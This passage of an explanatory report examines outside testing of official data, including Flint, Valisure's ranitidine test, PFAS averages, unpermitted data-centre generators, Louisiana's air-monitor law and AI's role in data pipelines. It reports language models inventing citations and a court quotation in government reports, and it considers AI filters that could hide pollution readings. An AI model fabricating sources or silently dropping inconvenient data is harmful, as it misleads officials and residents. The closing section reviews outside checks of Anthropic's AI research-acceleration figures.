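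In May 2018 residents joined the dispute with an open letter, which Associated Press reported more than 60 of them had signed. They accused Edwards of bullying, of speaking for them without permission and of portraying them as "dumb" and "dirty". They denied that residents as a whole had stopped washing and called his claims about it unscientific, because he had not asked them about their bathing habits. The later correction to the 80 per cent figure shows that they had some reason to be suspicious of the numbers.

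Edwards sued three critics for $3 million, including Melissa Mays, the Flint activist, who had signed the letter. He said the letter was full of falsehoods and had damaged his reputation. He also alleged in the suit that Mays had told him she had manipulated a test kit in 2016 to exaggerate the lead in her water. Her lawyer told Donnelly that the outcome showed the judge had found this allegation irrelevant or not credible.

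Judge Urbanski dismissed *Edwards v. Schwartz et al* in March 2019. He reasoned that the letter was so heated that readers would expect "something less than scrupulous factual accuracy" and would take its accusations as opinion (Urbanski, 2019). He also ruled that his court had no jurisdiction over two of the defendants in connection with the letter. The case ended before the two sides exchanged evidence, so the court did not decide whether Edwards had bullied anyone or whether Mays had tampered with a sample.

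Neither the licensing inquiry nor the lawsuit involved water tests. McElmurry's exaggerated record is a reason to check FACHEP's work carefully, but it does not show that its bacterial counts were wrong. Edwards's conduct towards his critics has just as little bearing on his lead results, which the state's own figures matched from 2016. Whether FACHEP was right about the cause of the outbreak depends on its data and statistics, and KWR's criticisms of those are more relevant than the personal quarrel.

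### How Valisure's test created a carcinogen

Valisure, an online pharmacy in Connecticut, has its own laboratory and tests every batch of medicine it sells. In September 2019 it petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recall ranitidine, a common heartburn drug best known as Zantac. Valisure (2019) reported that every product it had tested contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people. The amounts ranged from about 2.4 million to 3.3 million nanograms (ng) per tablet, compared with the FDA's limit of 96 ng a day.

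Three million nanograms is 3 milligrams, or 2 per cent of the 150 milligrams of ranitidine in a tablet. Manufacturers are unlikely to have overlooked that much of an impurity for decades. Emery Pharma, another laboratory, says in *N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) in Ranitidine* that it expected any real contamination to be more subtle and suspected that the heat used in the test was responsible.

Valisure had sealed each sample in a small container, heated it to 130 °C for 15 minutes and measured the NDMA in the vapour. The method works for many drugs, and the FDA had published it for blood pressure medicines. Ranitidine is different because its molecule contains both ingredients of NDMA, a dimethylamine group at one end and a group of nitrogen and oxygen atoms at the other. Heat breaks the molecule apart and lets these ingredients combine, so the instrument correctly measures NDMA that was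 not in the tablet when the test began.

Valisure said in its petition that it suspected this. It developed a second method at 37 °C, body temperature, and tried it on tablets from one of the batches it had already tested.

| Test | NDMA per tablet or dose (ng) |
|---|---|
| Valisure at 130 °C, same batch | 2,951,649 |
| Valisure at 37 °C, tablet alone or in artificial stomach fluid | none detected |
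| The same stomach fluid with a lot of added nitrite | 23,600 |
| The same with twice as much nitrite | 304,500 |
| FDA's cooler method, various products | almost none to 860 |

Valisure's main evidence that ranitidine might form NDMA inside people came from its tests with nitrite, which is present in processed meat and which bacteria can produce in the stomach. But Valisure detected NDMA only at very large doses of nitrite. The lower of the two doses that produced it was about 170 milligrams of sodium nitrite in 100 millilitres of fluid, roughly what US rules allow in 850 grams of cured meat. At less than half that dose, Valisure detected none.

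A tablet reported as "none detected" could still have exceeded the FDA's daily limit, because the cooler method could not detect less than 100 ng, which is slightly more than that limit.

On 2 October 2019 the FDA warned laboratories not to use the heated method on ranitidine. Its own tests separated the chemicals in a liquid at lower temperatures. The FDA's *Laboratory Tests* reports NDMA in every sample, with a maximum of 860 ng in one 300-milligram tablet. That is nine times the daily limit, but Valisure's highest result was nearly 4,000 times higher. Other products were well within the limit. The FDA compared the levels to those in grilled or smoked meat. It also found that no extra NDMA formed in artificial stomach fluid.

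An FDA scientist quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, concluded that laboratories should confirm a result with a second method that works on a different principle. As with Volkswagen's cars, repeating the same test would not have exposed the problem.

The FDA nevertheless asked companies to take all ranitidine off the US market in April 2020. Further testing had shown that NDMA builds up in the tablets as they age, and faster in warm conditions. A tablet that met the limit at the factory could exceed it after months in a hot warehouse or a bathroom cabinet. Valisure's headline figure was wrong by a factor of thousands, but the company was right that the molecule was unstable and that some tablets contained too much NDMA.

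Thousands of people with cancer sued the manufacturers. They had to show that ranitidine can cause cancer, which a tablet exceeding a precautionary limit does not establish. In December 2022 Robin Rosenberg, the federal judge in Florida handling the combined cases, excluded the plaintiffs' scientific experts and ruled for the companies. She wrote that "there is no scientist outside this litigation who concluded ranitidine causes cancer" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2022). She also criticised the plaintiffs' scientists for using unreliable methods and not documenting how they had done their experiments.

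The ruling ended about 50,000 claims but left thousands of cases in state courts, according to Fierce Pharma's *GSK, Sanofi, Pfizer and Boehringer Ingelheim free from federal Zantac litigation*. The court did not find that the tablets were free of NDMA or that the FDA had been wrong to withdraw them.

### Five checks for an outside test

These cases suggest five checks that a reader can make without a laboratory.

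| Check | Water Defense | FACHEP | Valisure's heated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the method give the right answer on samples with known contents? | No evidence that it did | The state's published criticism was mainly of the analysis, not the laboratory work | Not for ranitidine, because heat created NDMA |
| Did the testers measure what people actually drink, breathe or swallow? | Often not | Partly: the bacteria came from local plumbing, but mostly belonged to a type not found in patients | No: nobody swallows a tablet heated to 130 °C |
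| Is the comparison fair? | No: it tested no other city, and the legal limit assumes a different method | Partly: it compared Flint with other places, but reviewers wanted the raw numbers | No: the limit applies to NDMA in the tablet, not NDMA made by the test |
| Does a different method or team agree? | No: its own bottle gave a sixth of the reading | Disputed | On the presence of NDMA, yes; on the amount, no |
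| Do the conclusions stay within what the test measured? | No: it went from chemicals in a sponge to danger in the bath | Disputed: reviewers said it treated an association as a cause | No: the amounts did not show what forms in the body |

The first check matters most for claims about amounts. Readers can look for any mention of blanks, known samples or a recognised method. Without any such mention, the number deserves little weight, even if the testers are honest and the laboratory has good equipment. The residents' 2015 survey passed this check.

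The table omits financial and personal interests because almost everyone in these disputes had one. Valisure, which tests medicines independently, asked the FDA to require such testing, but it also stopped selling ranitidine and did not expect a refund for its stock. An interest is a reason to apply the five checks more strictly, but it can't replace them. The checks apply equally to official figures. Flint's 2015 lead result would have failed the second check because the city had mostly tested the wrong homes.

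Openness makes it possible to check outside tests. Valisure published its method, its batch numbers and the lower-temperature results that undermined its headline finding, and the FDA publicly identified the fault within 23 days. Water Defense published many numbers but not the information needed to interpret them, and Smith took more than two years to retract his warnings.

How much proof people need before acting also depends on how much harm the precaution could do. Someone who switches from ranitidine to another heartburn drug on weak evidence usually loses little, but people who stop washing during an outbreak of shigellosis may become seriously ill. A warning against bathing therefore needs much better evidence than measurements from an uncalibrated sponge.

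## New findings and new legal limits, 2023 to 2026

In three recent US cases, outsiders filled part of a gap in official data. Federal water data list small amounts of some industrial chemicals as zero, New Jersey had no emissions record for dozens of generators at a data centre, and federal agencies declined to test soil after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. In Louisiana, a 2024 law restricts what community groups may do with readings from cheap air monitors, so even a correct reading there can have no legal effect.

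### PFAS results that count as zero

PFAS are a large family of industrial chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. Researchers have linked some of them to cancers, hormonal disruption and high cholesterol. A federal programme requires water systems across the country to test for 29 of them and sets a minimum reporting level (MRL) for each, in parts per trillion (ppt). The MRL is the lowest concentration that the EPA expects laboratories everywhere to measure reliably. Any lower result goes into the database as "<MRL".

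The reporting levels differ between chemicals. Pace Labs' *Making Sense of UCMR 5 Results*, an article by a commercial laboratory, gives 6 ppt for PFBA and 3 ppt for PFHxA. A laboratory testing water with 5 ppt of each would therefore report a number for PFHxA but not for PFBA. A utility that tells customers PFBA was "not detected" may mean only that the amount was below the reporting level.

Gehendra Kharel, an environmental scientist at Texas Christian University, and colleagues studied how these missing numbers affect national averages and published their results in *Cell Reports Sustainability* in October 2026. They used about 1.86 million test results from 9,991 community water systems, according to Lapointe (2026) in *Forever Chemical Levels in US Drinking Water May Be More Than Twice*. About 98 per cent of the results were below the reporting level, and the usual averaging method counts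 them all as zero.

Suppose ten samples are tested for a chemical with a reporting level of 3 ppt. One contains 12 ppt and the other nine are recorded as "<3". The average is 1.2 ppt if those nine count as zero, and almost 3.9 ppt if they are all just under 3. The database does not show where the true average falls between these two values.

Kharel's team used a statistical model to generate 500 plausible values for each hidden result. For the 25 PFAS that laboratories had detected at least once, the usual average was 44 per cent of the main model's estimate.

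The usual average is almost certainly too low, because it is right only if every sample reported as "<MRL" (below the minimum reporting level) contained no PFAS. The size of the error is less certain, since 98 per cent of the results are reported that way and the model has to estimate them from a small and unusually contaminated minority. If many water systems have no PFAS, a model that assigns each of them a small amount will overestimate the total, and generating 500 values instead of five will not correct that.

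Kharel told Lapointe that the finding was an estimate, not a measurement, and did not show whether anyone's water was unsafe. A laboratory could test the estimate by reanalysing a random selection of the "<MRL" samples with a more sensitive method.

While counting low results as zero understates contamination, leaving them out exaggerates it. NRDC (2026), an environmental campaign group, published 95th percentiles for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known PFAS, using only the samples in which laboratories had detected them. According to a note beneath the figures, the percentiles fall to 4.5 and 4.4 ppt if the other samples are included.

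A 95th percentile of all the samples avoids both problems if it is above the reporting level. Like the 90th percentile for lead, it depends on the order of the results, and a hidden result ranks near the bottom whatever its exact value.

The unreported amounts affect estimates of how much PFAS people drink more than they affect compliance. NRDC counted 1,720 water systems, 17 per cent of those tested, with results above at least one federal limit. These systems serve about 80 million people. The results above the limits were high enough to report, so the count does not depend on Kharel's model.

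But a reporting level is based on what laboratories can measure, not on what is safe. The EPA (2024) set its health goal for PFOA and PFOS at zero, but its enforceable limits take feasibility into account. In May 2026 it proposed giving water systems two more years to meet these limits. Betanzo and Speight (2026) argue that the extension would not benefit most systems or most of the population.

Kharel suggests that agencies publish the reporting levels, say how often results fall below them, and give two averages, one that counts those results as zero and one that allows for the unreported amounts. He advises residents to ask what "not detected" means in their own water report and which chemicals the laboratory tested for.

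The second question matters because a chemical that is not on the list does not appear in the data, even as "<MRL". One example is PFMOAA, which has contaminated wells in North Carolina. Sorg (2026) reports in *EPA Won't Tell North Carolina What It Knows About a Chemical* that the state asked the EPA for information about a PFAS in the drinking water of a quarter of a million people and has not received it.

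### Generators without permits in Vineland

DataOne is building a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the centre could draw up to 350 megawatts, more than twice what the whole city uses. The company applied for a permit to run more than 30 large gas engines, but state officials found several deficiencies in the application. DataOne withdrew it in May 2026 and said it would use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Until those were ready, the site ran on gas generators the size of lorry trailers.

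In August 2026 Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, flew a drone beside the site with a thermal camera, which can distinguish running generators from idle ones by their heat. Simon (2026) reported in *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* that at least 45 of the 62 generators were running. The state's environment department confirmed that it had issued no permits for them and had no applications under review.

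Because the generators had no permit, the state had no official figure for their pollution that anyone could check. New Jersey treats a site as a "major source" if it could emit more than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a year. Such a site needs an environmental review, the best available pollution controls and a period for public comment before construction begins.

The drone made the generators' existence public and showed how many were in use. The department already knew about them because state inspectors had seen them on 29 July. Simon's *REVEALED* (2026) later used public records, including a letter from DataOne to the department, to work out how long the generators had been there.

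| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The first generators arrive |
| October 2025 | 16 generators start running |
| December 2025 | State inspectors visit but do not observe the generators |
| February 2026 | Another 16 start running |
| From March 2026 | Residents make more than 100 noise complaints |
| June 2026 | All 62 generators have been started |
| 29 July 2026 | State inspectors see the generators |
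| August 2026 | Floodlight films at least 45 of them running |
| 22 September 2026 | The state announces a fine |

Hayes reported that, according to the department, the generators had not been present in December. The company itself said 16 had been operating for about two months. The department declined to comment on the discrepancy. The residents had no instruments, but many of them named generators as the likely source of the noise, and their complaints were better evidence than the December inspection.

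According to the letter, the generators had run for a combined 46,000-plus hours by the time the inspectors noticed them. Xiaomeng Jin, an air pollution researcher at Rutgers University, estimated that they had emitted about 140 tons of NOx, or roughly six pounds for each hour a generator ran. Jin and Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, calculated that the site could emit more than 1,500 tons a year at full use.

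Nobody measured the exhaust, so the estimates rely on technical data about the generators. Volkswagen's diesels showed that real emissions can differ greatly from what a manufacturer's documents suggest. But the estimate of 1,500 tons is 60 times the threshold for a major source, so the conclusion that the site needed a major permit does not depend on a precise figure.

New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million, the state's largest penalty against a data centre. Under the state's penalty rules, published by Justia (2024), the department can charge up to $10,000 for a first offence and treat each day as a separate offence, so it could probably have asked for much more. It gave the company 45 days to obtain permits or stop, and let the generators keep running during that time. Buckheit suspected the company was "breathing a sigh of relief", according to Simon's *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators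 are illegal* (2026).

DataOne replied that it disagreed with the state's decision about its temporary generators but would apply for the permits. It also said it was moving to quiet, low-emission fuel cells and had the approvals it needed for them. The company can ask for a hearing, but its spokesperson did not say whether it would.

*New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026) shows that the state based its order on the July inspection, so it did not need the drone footage as evidence. The fine came 26 days after Floodlight published its story. Publicity may have sped it up, but Buckheit had already expected the department to act.

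### Soil tests after the Los Angeles fires

The fires of January 2025 destroyed thousands of buildings in and around Los Angeles, many of them old enough to contain lead paint. The US Army Corps of Engineers cleared burnt properties for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), removing the ash and up to six inches of soil. After earlier wildfires in California, officials had usually tested the remaining soil and sent crews back to dig deeper if it was still contaminated. This time FEMA declined to pay for those tests, arguing that they slowed recovery and that contamination deeper than six inches had generally been there before the fire.

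Los Angeles Times journalists collected soil and sent it to a laboratory. In May 2025 they reported that some properties in Altadena, one of the worst-hit areas, still had metals above California's residential standards after the Corps had finished its cleanup. University of Southern California researchers tested soil for residents and also found high lead levels in parts of the burn area. Los Angeles County's health department commissioned its own survey, which also found raised lead in and around Altadena, and the county began offering residents free tests.

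FEMA's argument about older contamination has some merit. Decades of lead paint and leaded petrol left lead in the soil of many American cities, and without samples from before the fire it is hard to know how much the fire added. But the source of the lead affects only who should pay to remove it, and a test after the clean-up would have shown each family whether its soil was safe for children to play in.

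The number of properties that fail also depends on the standard used. California's screening level for lead in residential soil is 80 parts per million, while the EPA's is 200. Soil with 120 parts per million exceeds only California's level, so a resident and a federal official could agree on the reading but disagree about whether the property was clean.

### Louisiana's air and the 2024 law

Chemical plants in Louisiana make and use ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer after long exposure. The EPA estimates how much of it people breathe by putting companies' reported emissions into a computer model. If a plant does not report all its leaks, the estimate will be too low even if the model is good.

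In early 2023 a team from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. *Ethylene Oxide in Southeastern Louisiana's Petrochemical Corridor* (Robinson et al., 2024) reported concentrations of the gas well above the EPA's modelled estimates across much of the area. Cancer risk depends more on the yearly average than on short-term readings, and a few weeks of driving cannot establish that average. The readings are stronger evidence that the model was missing emissions than of any particular resident's risk.

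Few residents' groups could afford such a laboratory, so they mostly use small sensors. Under the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act (CAMRA), which the state passed in 2024, a group that monitors the air in order to allege a breach of clean air laws must use methods that the EPA has approved for official monitors. According to Legal Newsline, a particle monitor that meets this requirement costs $58,691, compared with $289 for the kind that community groups usually buy. Groups that violate CAMRA could face fines of $32,500 a day.

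The law's defenders say it protects the quality of evidence. David Cresson, president of the Louisiana Chemical Association, told Legal Newsline that residents remain free to publish their findings and raise concerns. In his view, data that lead to penalties or serve as the only basis for a lawsuit should meet the standards that already apply to industry and government.

This is a serious argument. Cheap particle sensors usually shine light through the air and measure how much it scatters. Damp air makes particles swell and scatter more light, so an uncorrected sensor can read too high, especially in a climate as humid as Louisiana's. Water Defense's sponge showed how much fear a poorly calibrated instrument can cause, and a company should not be fined because of one.

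But an inaccurate sensor can still be useful if somebody checks it. A group can run its sensor beside an approved monitor for a few weeks, measure how far the two differ and correct the later readings. For the price of one approved monitor, it could buy about 200 cheap sensors, which would be much better at showing where the air is worst, street by street. The regulator could then test those streets with an approved instrument before penalising anyone. California's regulator likewise did its own tests before acting against Volkswagen.

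CAMRA's requirements also depend on what a group wants to say. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court brief for six community groups challenging the law, Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues (2025) point out that a group need not use approved methods if it stays silent about possible violations. A group could therefore use a $289 sensor to reassure its neighbours, but would need an approved monitor to allege that a plant was breaking the law. Applying a stricter rule to bad news will tend to make the air look cleaner in published readings than it is, even if, as defenders could answer, only the allegation can lead to a penalty.

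### The lawsuit over the Louisiana law

The six groups sued in May 2025. Environmental Integrity Project's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) names two senior officials of the state's environment department and the attorney general, who share responsibility for enforcing the law. The groups argue that the law violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act. They also point out that the federal government has encouraged people to use cheap sensors. The EPA lends them to community groups, including some in Louisiana, and has paid for others through grants.

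Official monitors cannot easily fill the gap. Bookbinder and colleagues cite a report by the state's environment department, which estimates that regulatory-grade monitors cost $791,000 per site, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run. A state task force had called for more air monitoring near industry, but Floodlight's *Environmental groups sue over Louisiana's ban on community air monitoring* reports that the call appeared to be having little effect.

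In court, the state's lawyers described CAMRA as a rule of evidence that does not restrict what community groups can do. If that is right, a group can post any reading but may be unable to rely on it in a legal case. Bookbinder and colleagues reply that the environment department had itself recognised that the law imposes requirements on community monitoring programmes. They say the law restricts how groups collect, use and share data, and that groups could be penalised for breaking it.

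The uncertainty has already made one of the six groups, Micah 6:8 Mission, afraid to post its monitor's readings on Facebook, which has also made it harder for anyone else to check them. The group bought the monitor for the city of Sulphur with an EPA grant. According to the groups' lawyers, it recorded unhealthy levels of particles on more than two thirds of the days it ran. Without a comparison with an approved monitor, that share may be too high.

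In September 2025, the groups asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Public Citizen, one of the organisations representing them, listed no ruling on its page *Rise St. James v. Burdette* as of December 2025.

### Who can turn a reading into an order

Sometimes a better test refutes an outside reading, as the FDA's did with Valisure's headline figure. In other cases an authority accepts or independently confirms the reading and then acts, as happened with Volkswagen, and with DataOne once the state had confirmed that its generators had no permits. A reading can also be accurate but legally useless, because no authority has to act on it or because the law prevents people from using it.

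An accurate test result can have no legal force even without a law like Louisiana's. In Altadena, a family whose soil tested above California's standard had good reason to keep children off it, but the result did not oblige FEMA to send the Army Corps of Engineers back. Readings can also lose influence when nobody publishes them, as happened to the US embassies' air data in 2025.

Which authority can act depends on the kind of pollution and on who is responsible for it.

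| Reading | Who can order action | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| PFAS in tap water | The EPA or the state's drinking water regulator | Most PFAS have no enforceable federal limit |
| Unpermitted generators in New Jersey | The state's environment department | The company can ask for a hearing |
| Air pollution in Louisiana | The state's environment department, the EPA or a court | CAMRA may penalise a group that uses an unapproved sensor |
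| Contaminated soil on land the Corps has cleared | FEMA, which directs the federal clean-up | FEMA did not make soil tests a condition of finishing the work |

If a state regulator is unwilling to enforce the Clean Air Act, the EPA or members of the public can. The EPA can act on any information available to it, and it can pay a reward to someone whose information leads to a penalty. In Vineland, though, the EPA told Floodlight that air permits were New Jersey's responsibility. Members of the public can sue a polluter in federal court after giving the EPA and the state 60 days' notice.

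People with outside measurements can use either route, but the groups in Louisiana say the state could punish them under CAMRA for doing so. If the court agrees that federal law overrides CAMRA, they could take a cheap sensor's readings to the EPA or a judge without risking a state fine. They would still have to show that the readings were accurate.

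## What changes when AI produces or filters official data

AI systems now help turn measurements into published information. In an AI-mediated channel, an AI system collects, fills in, checks, selects, summarises or explains data on its way from measurement to the public. AI could repeat the kinds of failures that people caused in Flint and Walkerton, or prevent some of them. In England, it has already helped outsiders find unreported sewage spills.

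### False references in government reports

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost AU$440,000, or about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found that it cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

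Rudge alerted the media, and a journalist passed the concerns to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report. The journalist questioned references to works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. One reference was to a 2021 book about Centrelink, the welfare agency, and gave a publisher and page numbers. A specialist in a small field may notice a citation to a book that a colleague never wrote, but few other readers would look it up.

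Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's language models through a Microsoft service, and refunded part of its fee. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. The missing papers may not have affected them, but the false quotation is harder to dismiss because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. In comments carried by Newsday, Rudge objected that Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that relied on it. In November Fortune reported allegations of fabricated research in another Deloitte report, for which a Canadian government had paid more than a million dollars.

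The United States had a similar case in May 2025, when the White House published a report on children's health by its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission. The report cited more than 500 studies and other sources. Reporters for NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* contacted people listed as authors and learned that they had never written some of the studies.

The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and replaced seven false references the same day. NOTUS reporters Kennard and Manto (2025) found in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that five of the replacements were completely different references and two were real studies by the same authors. If a claim didn't change when its source was replaced, it probably wasn't based on that source.

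AI's role in the MAHA report is less certain. The Washington Post, in a story reproduced in Bill Marler's *MAHA and AI*, found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. Some web addresses also contained "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's tools. This is good evidence that somebody used AI to collect references, but it does not show that AI invented the seven false ones. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Law360 that nobody could know for certain whether AI had helped to make the report, although the report resembled earlier cases in which AI had been used.

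Both cases involve references, so they don't show that AI has corrupted a water or air measurement. References are also unusually easy to check, because a reader can search a library or ask the supposed author. If a language model had changed a lead result from 18 ppb to 8 ppb, nobody could have looked up the correct value.

### AI at each of the six stages

An official figure passes through six stages between the choice of site and publication, and AI could do some of the work at each. The last column of the table is a judgement about AI's likely effect, not a measurement.

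| Stage | What AI might do | Earlier failure it could repeat | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to measure | Pick homes from pipe records | Flint tested mostly low-risk homes | Rarer if the records are good, harder to see if they are bad |
| Taking the sample | Plan visits, or predict them | Southern Water's staff predicted test dates | Cheaper for a dishonest operator |
| Running the instrument | Correct readings and fill gaps | Walkerton's foreman entered results without testing | Harder to see |
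| Deciding which readings to keep | Reject apparent errors | Flint dropped two high results | Less favouritism, but harder to see |
| Reducing them to a summary | Do the calculations | A Michigan official described the wrong method for the 90th percentile | Rarer |
| Publishing and explaining | Draft reports and answer residents | CDC's misleading sentence about Washington's children | Likelier |

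AI learns from past records, so it can repeat their faults when it chooses where to sample. A model trained to pick homes like the ones Flint had sampled would have kept choosing the wrong homes, and this method would have looked more scientific than having an employee ask colleagues for samples.

Filling gaps in monitoring data with estimates can hide pollution. Suppose an air monitor reads 20 µg/m³, goes offline for four hours while smoke keeps the level at 180, and reads 24 when it comes back. Software that estimates the missing hours from the readings on either side would enter about 22 for each. With a gap, readers can at least see that data are missing. The EPA could not have screened for monitors that go offline on polluted days if software had already filled the gaps with plausible numbers.

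A filter for apparent errors can do similar damage. In the earlier example of ten homes, the results were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 18 and 40 ppb, with a median of 3.5 and a 90th percentile of 18. A program that rejects anything more than ten times the median would drop the 40. The 90th percentile of the remaining nine results is roughly the eighth, which is 8 ppb, so the city would pass. Unlike Flint's regulator, the program would treat every city's samples alike, but it would tend to remove the results that lead tests are meant to find.

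Investigators would have less evidence if an AI had filtered the data. In Flint they had emails, a handwritten note and officials they could interview, but an automated filter may leave only a log, or no record at all. However, investigators could rerun the filter on made-up test results to see which ones it drops.

AI probably makes failures more likely at the last stage because it can write a fluent explanation that nobody has checked. When CDC published its misleading sentence in 2004, everyone could read the same words, and GAO could later trace how other agencies had used them. But a chatbot may answer each resident differently, and an auditor cannot find out what the chatbot told people unless the agency keeps the conversations.

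If many agencies use the same AI model, they may make the same mistakes, much as a wrong divisor would cause the same error in every bGeigie's readings. An outsider who checks a figure with that model could repeat the mistake and take the match as confirmation.

### Automation and the unreported sewage spills

Automation can also stop people from manipulating data, as it probably did when monitors in Chinese cities began sending readings straight to the central government. The gain probably came largely from denying local officials the chance to alter the readings, which did not require sophisticated software. An AI system that corrects the readings on the way would give that chance to whoever sets it up.

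Outsiders can also use AI. In England, sewage works hold excess water in storm tanks when it rains. Their permits let them release untreated sewage from the tanks only in exceptional rain and while still treating a minimum flow. Since 2016, water companies have reported spills recorded by monitors on the overflows. By 2020 the reports covered about 70 per cent of overflows, but records for earlier years were much less complete.

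*Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning* (Hammond, Suttie and colleagues, 2021) looked for unreported spills at two sewage works run by the same company. One member of the team was from WASP, a local campaign group. The team got flow measurements taken every 15 minutes, covering more than 8,000 days, through requests that the company had to answer under environmental information law.

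The measurements covered only treated water leaving the works, but a spill changes the pattern of that flow. On a normal day, the flow is low at night, peaks after mid-morning and has a smaller peak in the evening. During a spill, some sewage leaves through the storm tanks instead of going through treatment, so the daily flow curve flattens.

The team also had overflow monitor records for 917 days. It labelled a day as a spill if the tanks had overflowed for at least three hours, and used the labelled days to train a program for each works to recognise the flattened curve. Given a random spill day and a random normal day, the programs could tell which was which at least 96 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues then ran the programs on 7,160 days without reported spills, and the programs classified 926 of them as likely spill days.

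Some of the 926 are probably errors. On the training days, the programs wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of normal days at the smaller works and 2 per cent at the larger one. At those rates they would wrongly flag up to about 250 of 7,160 days, and programs usually do worse on new data. But the company's own alarms supported 455 of the 926, although one type of alarm at the larger works had proved unreliable. In a later test on 87 new days at that works, the program's results matched the overflow monitor's 93 per cent of the time. Most of the unreported spills were therefore probably real, though the exact number is uncertain.

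The study also suggested that the smaller works was breaking its permit. Of the 274 spills its monitor recorded, 141 began when the treated flow was below 80 per cent of the minimum. None of the spills at the larger works did. The pattern is strong evidence but may not prove an offence, because the permit limit applies to sewage entering treatment and the works recorded only water coming out.

A study of two sewage works cannot show how common unreported spills are in England, particularly since the team chose them partly because their data were available. The method also depends on the company's figures. In spring 2020 the smaller works recorded almost no flow on more than half of the days, so the team could not use that period. A company could hide spills by losing data in the same way.

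Other investigators have used evidence that companies do not control. In *Early detection and environmental drivers of sewage fungus outbreaks in rivers*, Albini, Lester and colleagues combined machine learning with microscopy to count sewage fungus, bacteria that grow into visible masses in polluted water. They sampled 11 English rivers, six of which received sewage. Their method measures the effect on the river, so it would still work if a company's flow records were missing or false. A BBC Panorama investigation found one company dumping sewage without a permit, according to the environmental initiative Back to Blue.

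### Anthropic's figures for its own progress

AI companies also publish figures about themselves that outsiders find hard to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on how much AI is speeding up its research, for example. That speedup matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build new ones could develop dangerous models faster than outsiders can assess them.

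Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. A private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

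METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was true on that estimate, just as 14.9 ppb of lead is below a limit of 15, but it was misleading because it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

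METR also made its own estimate, working with Anthropic's internal data from August to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate from test scores as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

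That estimate alone does not show that Anthropic was wrong in August. The August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the increase to AI and called that judgement very uncertain. The contrast between Anthropic's public and private versions is stronger evidence that it understated the acceleration.

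Outsiders had little chance of seeing this because they could sample only the models that Anthropic had released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a reader of the public results could reasonably see a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less convincing and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

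The public still cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The concern is plausible, especially to people who think AI is already advancing too quickly, but the company also has a commercial interest in keeping the details secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

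METR was independent in that it took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other research. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Like a laboratory that recalculates another laboratory's average without retesting the samples, METR would get a wrong estimate if Anthropic's test scores were wrong.

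METR disclosed two other pressures. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had tighter terms. It was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously.

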